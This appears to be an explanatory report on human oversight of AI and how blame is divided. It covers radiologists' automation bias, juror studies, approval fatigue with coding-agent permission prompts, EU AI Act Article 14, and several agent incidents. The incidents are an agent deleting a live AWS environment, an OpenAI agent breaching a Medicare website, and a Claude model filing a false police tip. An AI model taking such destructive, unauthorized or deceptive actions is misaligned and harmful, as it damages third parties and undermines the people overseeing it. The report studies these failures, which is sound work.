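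The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop), or had no part in them once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two arrangements, and both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect for a study of this kind. The corresponding differences for the IT staff and the board were above 0.73, and ratings of the AI system hardly changed. These participants mostly cared whether the nurse was involved at all, although lawyers and engineers carefully distinguish the first two arrangements.

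The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that people would consider morally decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and its likely effects. When the system failed these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse did not measurably change. The effects were statistically clear but modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

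Participants therefore blamed the people behind a badly controlled system without excusing the person operating it. A jury dividing fault by percentages cannot do this, because every point it adds to the company's share must be taken from someone else's. The hospital participants rated each party separately, so their answers cannot be converted into a split like 67 to 33. They also considered only one type of error, and a nurse doing her job may attract more sympathy than a speeding driver with his hand on the floor.

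## Radiologists who read scans with AI: measured ability and measured blame

Crash investigators could only estimate how many attentive drivers would have stopped for Elaine Herzberg. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are easier to test because researchers can give them old scans with known diagnoses, along with computer advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Other researchers have asked members of the public to judge a radiologist whose mistake harmed a patient, so there is experimental evidence on both complaints within one profession.

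Typically, a program marks suspicious areas on a scan or suggests how to classify it, and a radiologist decides what the scan shows and signs the report. Radiologists have some advantages over the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo. They see the same image as the program, they have trained for years to read scans without help, and they have to give an answer for every patient.

### When the advice is wrong

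In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

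| Experience | Correct answers when the advice was right | Correct answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. But nobody read the scans without advice, so the gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly advised cases combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic, and that no patient depended on the answers. The tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly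 came from an AI system or a human expert.

A more recent experiment used a commercial product and included unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the program missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the program. Any practice from the first round should have helped them, so it can't explain the fall.

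Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. When the program had missed a cancer, the readers looked slightly less closely. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are small compared with the fall in accuracy. The readers may have looked at the right place and, without a mark there, decided that it was harmless.

By contrast, on cases where the program had wrongly marked something, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly judged healthy) rose from 21 per cent without the program to 39 per cent with it. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the program, although it had marked three places. It had given those marks scores of only 10 to 35 per cent, which may have reassured the readers.

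Less experienced doctors seem to be more easily swayed by false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When a program wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63 per cent. Each group made only 30 such readings, so these figures are rough.

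Doctors can also interpret an image correctly and still follow an AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainees classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. These trainees are harder to excuse than a reader who never saw the problem, because they had the right answer and gave it up.

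### Explanations and training as remedies

One proposed remedy is to show doctors what the program's advice is based on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study of heatmaps led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Heatmaps are coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the program. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without help, then with AI advice, then with both advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category.

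When the altered advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1 per cent of cases. With heatmaps, this fell to 17.8 per cent. The least experienced readers improved from 41.7 to 20 per cent, but the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six cases. The heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Six readers are also too few to compare reliably by experience.

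The result is more encouraging than Sánchez's assessment of such explanations. Sánchez warns that they are approximations computed after the program makes its prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation could make doctors trust wrong advice more. Heatmaps may have helped in Milan because a radiologist could look at the coloured area and see that nothing was there, whereas a written justification for a diagnosis is harder to check.

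The evidence on training is less clear. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues who received the normal advice. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

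### Whether skill fades

Most of the medical evidence on the loss of skill that Bainbridge described comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the live video.

A 2025 study of four Polish centres that had begun to use such a program routinely compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 endoscopists who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

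The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might explain the fall. For example, the patients may have changed because doctors were now examining some with AI and others without.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

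| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The results are consistent with a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, but hardly with one as large as the Polish study reported.

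Both results may be correct. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, AI helped doctors mainly with small growths, and the Norwegian study's measure excluded anything under 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. It's too early to say that routine use of AI makes doctors worse at working alone. Neither study tested radiologists.

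### What doctors and AI achieve together

Experiments with planted errors measure how people cope with bad advice, but they do not show whether patients are better off overall. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes in detail. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either with AI support or by the usual double reading. Doctors with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that doctors weren't overlooking dangerous cases. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

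MASAI did not test the program on its own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a 2022 study of breast screening by Christian Leibig and colleagues, in which combining radiologists with AI gave better results than either alone. The case for keeping a human in the loop is that if doctors and programs make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's.

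Combining doctors with AI does not always work. Sánchez reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. A second opinion helps only someone who can tell when to accept it. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly, but that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

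Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs during ordinary hospital work. When the AI program flagged a clot, radiologists disagreed 30 per cent of the time in the first year but only 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the researchers could not tell which. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, although each radiologist was reading almost twice as many of these scans a month. Some radiologists rejected half of the program's flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so people with the same formal role did very different amounts of checking.

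Radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it and still miss cancers they would have caught alone. These results therefore do not support a general claim that radiologists are unable to do the job.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how the public would judge a radiologist in court. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist accused of missing either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report that participants answered only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. A "no" meant siding with the patient.

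The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the part played by AI varied.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and 1 per cent of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

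The lung cancer case produced a similar pattern. Between 63 and 66 per cent of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI or when the AI had also missed the cancer. The share was 56.4 per cent when participants knew how rarely the AI missed anything, and 78.7 per cent when the radiologist had overruled a correct flag from the AI.

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI. Agreeing with an incorrect AI did not significantly reduce blame compared with using no AI, unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. Another group, told that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, was more sympathetic to a radiologist who had overruled it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's suggestion that people often assume AI "is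 magic and gets everything perfect".

Some of the extra blame is reasonable. A correct flag shows the radiologist where to look, and overlooking something is usually worse after a prompt than without one. But the flag's value as a warning depends on how often the program is wrong. If half of its alarms are false, a careful doctor will have to dismiss many of them. And if a program that rarely misses anything misses a bleed, that suggests the bleed was hard to see.

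The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed and that the AI had been right. Hindsight bias would make the flag look more convincing to them than it did to the radiologist. A related problem affects which cases reach a real court. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, the patient avoids unnecessary treatment and has no reason to sue, so the decisions to overrule AI that end in lawsuits are mostly the ones that went wrong.

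Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, whereas these participants read a short account and answered alone. So the experiment is better evidence of how AI changes people's judgments than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

### Later experiments on blame

Bernstein's team then tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI result affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, and 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

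The second reading seems to have persuaded people that the radiologist had been careful, but it may do less for patients. Pesapane's study also included cases in which the radiologists formed their own view before seeing the altered advice. They still wrongly changed a correct first impression in 33.9 per cent of them, close to the 36.1 per cent error rate when the advice came first. If both results hold up, reading a scan twice would protect the doctor from blame far better than it would protect the patient from bad advice. It would also take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

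Experiments on treatment decisions have found a similar penalty for going against AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the original experiment with 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it and added German participants, with 2,808 people in the final analysis (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In the scenario, a doctor consults an AI system about a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, then accepts or rejects its advice, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

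| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the second and third rows, the patient receives an unusual dose. The American public and the German physicians both judged this more leniently if the AI had recommended it. The German public made no clear distinction. The physicians' answers matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the effect of AI advice is not limited to countries with lay juries.

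The differences were less than one point, and the average in every group was above the middle of the scale. Most participants did not think the doctor had acted unreasonably, even after being told of the harm. They also judged the doctor no more harshly for rejecting unusual advice from the AI than for accepting it. They most clearly penalized disagreement with the AI when the doctor also departed from normal medical practice.

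### The radiologist's bind

A radiologist has to decide before knowing whether the AI is right. Radiologists who overrule a correct AI attract more blame than if they had made the same mistake without one, but they may still be answerable for a wrong diagnosis if they follow an incorrect AI. Sánchez explains that the law judges doctors by the customary standard of care, and that their use of AI still varies too much for the custom to be clear.

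Agreeing with the program is the safer choice for a doctor who worries about being sued. But a hospital needs the doctor to disagree when the program is wrong, and the reading experiments suggest that radiologists already do so too rarely. Fear of blame could make them do so even less often.

Dratsch argues in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that doctors who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. That is a good reason not to excuse every doctor who follows a machine. Accountability works best if doctors can expect a fair hearing when they examine a flag and reject it for a good reason. Juries could learn the program's error rates, and doctors could record why they disagreed with it.

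Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which the ethicist Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Britain's medical regulator had also received complaints about doctors misusing AI.

### The doctor as a liability sink

Critics call a clinician in this position a "liability sink" because they end up liable for the machine's mistakes. The term is close to the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe. Critics point out that an AI system cannot be sued. If the law treats its output as advice, the decision was the doctor's, and the manufacturer can say that a qualified professional was supposed to catch the error. The patient may also find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the software. The doctor is therefore the easiest person to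 hold liable, even for an error they had little chance of noticing.

Some evidence supports this account. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, observed in 2020 that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) write that physicians both are and feel legally responsible for protecting patients from harmful AI output. A hospital that asks a radiologist to catch every error while cutting the time for each scan fails Porter and colleagues' test of whether a role is achievable.

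But doctors do not always pay damages for their mistakes. Their employers may have to pay instead, although the doctors' careers can still suffer. Radiologists also have more control than the remote operator whose connection had dropped. They can often see the AI's mistake by looking at the scan, and the MASAI results suggest that many use AI well. The argument applies more strongly to errors that even a careful doctor could not detect.

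*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* calls for legal rules that spread liability among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of the radiologists surveyed expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

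One way to divide liability is by what each party could have found out or changed. The manufacturer decides how readily the program raises an alarm, the hospital chooses the program and sets the workload, and the radiologist examines the individual patient. Shared liability would give all of them a reason to prevent errors. It could also prolong disputes over who pays, and developers might hold back useful products if the rules were too strict.

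The Epic Sepsis Model is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out those figures, but a hospital could have checked the program against its own records before relying on it.

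## AI agents at work: the employee who approves and the company that answers

The programs that radiologists use give advice for a doctor to act on, while an AI agent takes actions itself. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code or send messages. A developer may give an agent a single instruction to fix a fault in a website. The agent then reads files, rewrites some of them, tests the result and may put it online.

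People can control an AI agent's work at several points. Before it starts, someone sets permissions that determine which systems the agent can reach and whether it can delete anything there. While it runs, someone may approve individual steps, or watch and interrupt. Someone may also review the result. A review at the end can catch bad code before customers use it, but it is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

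Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by its customers' software. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls and could not see everything its customers had built around the agents.

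### What repetition does to approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented. A plan usually comes before the work starts and concerns choices that a developer has opinions about, while a permission request interrupts the work over a single command.

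Anthropic also ran an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

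The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the result fits the older experiments on vigilance, and it weakens one argument for putting people in the loop. Baum and Laux compared a person in the loop to a gate that stays shut if the person does nothing. But a developer who wants to finish a task will respond, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get on with the work, so an inattentive developer lets requests through.

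Anthropic tried the same dangerous commands on an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers had caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It had a commercial interest in the result, because the change also lets its agents work longer without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison finds the reasoning convincing, since asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. But he points out that the check still misses 11 per cent.

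Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the check instead of asking the user about every step. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The user then gets the cases the software could not settle, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised in 1983. But users may think harder about a rare request than about the fiftieth in an afternoon. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

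### When people do stop an agent

The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command show that a reviewer can stop an agent, although the command would not have run whatever they clicked. In real work, people more often stop an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 per cent of its turns (stretches of work), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it run without asking for approval, which they did in more than 40 per cent of sessions. Anthropic thinks these users now approve fewer steps but step in when something goes wrong.

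In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32 per cent). For example, a developer might stop an agent that has misunderstood a program and explain how the program works. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. These figures are more encouraging than the experiment, but they include only the problems that people noticed.

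A person and an automated check can also divide the work of overseeing an agent. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next, so the user did not have to spot the one dangerous step among many harmless ones.

### The outage at Amazon

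Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other businesses. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS product had failed in December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays a senior AWS employee's claim that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon replied publicly the day after the original report. The *Financial Times* repeated its account in a later article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

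| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What failed | A cost calculator that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment" | "User error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI |
| Other AWS outages linked to AI tools | At least one more | The claim of a second event is "entirely false" |

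The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the change, but said that somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. If the newspaper is right about what the agent did, both the permissions and the agent's choice of action were causes in Porter and colleagues' sense. The deletion would have failed if the permissions had been narrower, and nobody would have noticed the permissions if the agent had chosen a less drastic solution.

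Amazon has good reason to stress the permissions, because a company can restrict them more reliably than it can predict an agent's choices. But a person with the same permissions might not have deleted a live system to fix a problem in it. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, describes a pattern he calls "goal-seeking behavior". For example, an agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. Brandwine was not discussing the December outage, but his description makes it harder to treat the agent's part in such an event as an accident that could have happened with any tool.

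"User error" also does not identify which user made the error. Amazon did not say who configured the role, or whether the engineers running Kiro knew how much it allowed. An engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much access deserves some of the blame, but one who inherited that access from another team and had no reason to suspect it was too broad has a much better excuse. Without these facts, nobody outside Amazon can say whether the engineers were to blame.

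The company's own conduct matters too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of the tool and were tracking adoption. After the outage, Amazon required a colleague to review access to live systems, much as Uber put a second person back in each car after the Tempe crash. Both companies could have had these checks on the operator from the start.

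This is at most a mild example of a moral crumple zone. Blaming the user protected the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, but the company did not name any engineer and announced changes to its own procedures.

A second dispute concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. The *Financial Times* reported that, according to a briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed the tool's wrong advice, which was based on an outdated internal wiki. In that incident the AI was a decision aid, and the engineer may have shown the same automation bias as the radiologists. Amazon again cited user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than they should have.

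### Two incidents with nobody watching

On 19 June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicine. It retrieved public and non-public files, but by late September investigators had found no evidence that it had reached personal information. No employee had approved the breach, and OpenAI said it learned of the incident only in August, while reviewing its models' past activity.

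Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
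| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses it at a press conference | 97 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "unacceptable". He criticised OpenAI for taking so long to report the breach and for sending the news to a general mailbox that Services Australia kept for cybersecurity tips from the public. The mailbox was a reasonable place to report a weakness in a website, but a poor place to report a break-in by the company's own agent. Government officials added to the delay by taking nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Albanese ordered a review and asked for advice on whether anybody had committed an offence.

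The second incident took place on 18 July, when Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, falsely writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

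Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and not forwarded to them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The police said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they also complained about the wait.

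Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this kind of incident and several others. The company wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact, that it had notified each government agency involved, and that it was changing how it trains its models.

People criticized the companies in both cases, and no employee became the public face of the failure. The same was true of the Therac-25 radiation machine, Elish's counterexample to the moral crumple zone. But OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents, so there was no customer's employee to blame. If a clerk at another firm had approved the tip form, the reaction might have been different.

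No operator was following the agent's work. One might have noticed the breach the day it happened, but OpenAI took almost eight weeks. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, thought the slow detection was the main lesson. He argued that if one of the richest AI companies cannot see what its agents are doing to other people's systems, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they specifically monitor their agents.

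Outsiders also depend on the company to disclose incidents. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

A company in this position can still blame the machine. After an earlier OpenAI incident became public in July, an expert quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026) warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become an excuse for the institutions behind it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make the same point about the word "autonomous" in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that when an agent deletes a live system, calling the deletion its own decision hides the choices of the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Amazon insisted that AI was not the cause, but its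 explanation, "user error", can hide many of the same choices.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

An employee who approves an agent's actions can refuse them, but other workers have to answer for a machine's decision they had no part in. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management who had used an AI system at work regularly for at least three months.

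The researchers found that the systems played three roles. As an assistant, the AI advised a professional, such as a clinician, who made the decision. As a manager, it scheduled or allocated work, and people had to justify departing from its plan. As an arbiter, it made the decision itself, for instance by refusing a loan, and a worker had to explain the result to the customer. The researchers call this worker an "explainer-of-record".

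One finance worker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another complained that the system left staff uninformed. Workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could do differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system did not account for, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they could not change or fully understand.

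SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a larger project with similar findings. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They found that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions that the workers had not made. If the workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, this duty tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer.

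Having to explain a decision is different from being to blame for it. Bank clerks have always had to deliver refusals from head office, but they could often at least ask a colleague there for the reasons or for an exception. Lee and her colleagues chose their 16 participants as contrasting cases, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is. They also did not interview customers or managers, who could have said whether they held the workers responsible.

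### One owner for each agent

Many companies are now advised to name one person as the accountable owner of each agent. In September 2026 the *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72 per cent of the 29 who replied agreed. The article on the results recommends, "Name a human accountable for every decision." It also recommends, "Govern the system, not the agent," so that developers and the companies that use agents share the responsibility.

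The argument for naming one person as an agent's owner is that when a whole organisation shares responsibility, nobody in it may take responsibility. One panellist, Simon Chesterman, described the result this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." A named owner has a reason to ask beforehand what the agent can delete, and outsiders know whom to call.

Amazon uses a version of this arrangement. Brandwine told the technology site The Register, as Hembree relays, that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". He prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage when somebody else runs it, he said, "that's still my responsibility". Hembree notes that Amazon sells agents and would gain if customers stopped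 checking every step, though this does not make Brandwine wrong about human attention.

SmarterArticles objects that a company can name a responsible person much more easily than it can share responsibility fairly. That person may be an employee who did not design the agent, cannot inspect it and has little power to stop it. A court or a newspaper will look for the named person first. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, but a busy company may only name someone, because that is easier.

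Critics have described two opposite practices as laundering. Amit Shah, a panellist who runs an AI company, said that calling agents autonomous decision makers allows "blame laundering". IBM, according to Hembree, warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", and called instead for human accountability at every stage of development. Both were concerned that responsibility would fall on a party that had little control, whether a machine or a junior employee.

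Approvers judge single commands in the middle of other work, which the experiment suggests they do badly. An owner has the advantage of deciding on permissions before the agent starts, with time to think and colleagues to consult. But this helps only if the owner can refuse to deploy the agent, narrow its access, read its logs and switch it off. Without those powers, the owner has a duty that Porter and colleagues would call unachievable.

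Even a powerful owner would not have prevented every failure described here. At Amazon, an owner who had checked the role could have found the excessive permissions before anyone ran Kiro. In the Medicare case, an owner at OpenAI would have given the Australian government someone to call, but could not have reported the breach in June without a monitoring system that detected it.

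## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a legal duty to have a capable overseer

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires that a person can oversee any "high-risk" system and has the skill and authority to do so. This leaves companies less freedom to decide how much power to give any accountable owner they name for an AI agent. Article 14 covers the design of the system, and Article 26 covers the person and the workplace.

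Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses it. The Act calls both "operators", a word that elsewhere means the person at the controls. Lawyers usually call that person the overseer.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

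### What the overseer must be able to do

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

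The article then lists five things that the overseer must be enabled to do. A program that ranks job applicants can illustrate them.

| Clause | What the overseer must be enabled to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Knowing that it scores career breaks badly, and noticing if it starts rejecting everyone from one college |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a low score can make a good application look weak |
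| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "60" is a rank, a percentage or a prediction |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing someone it rejected |
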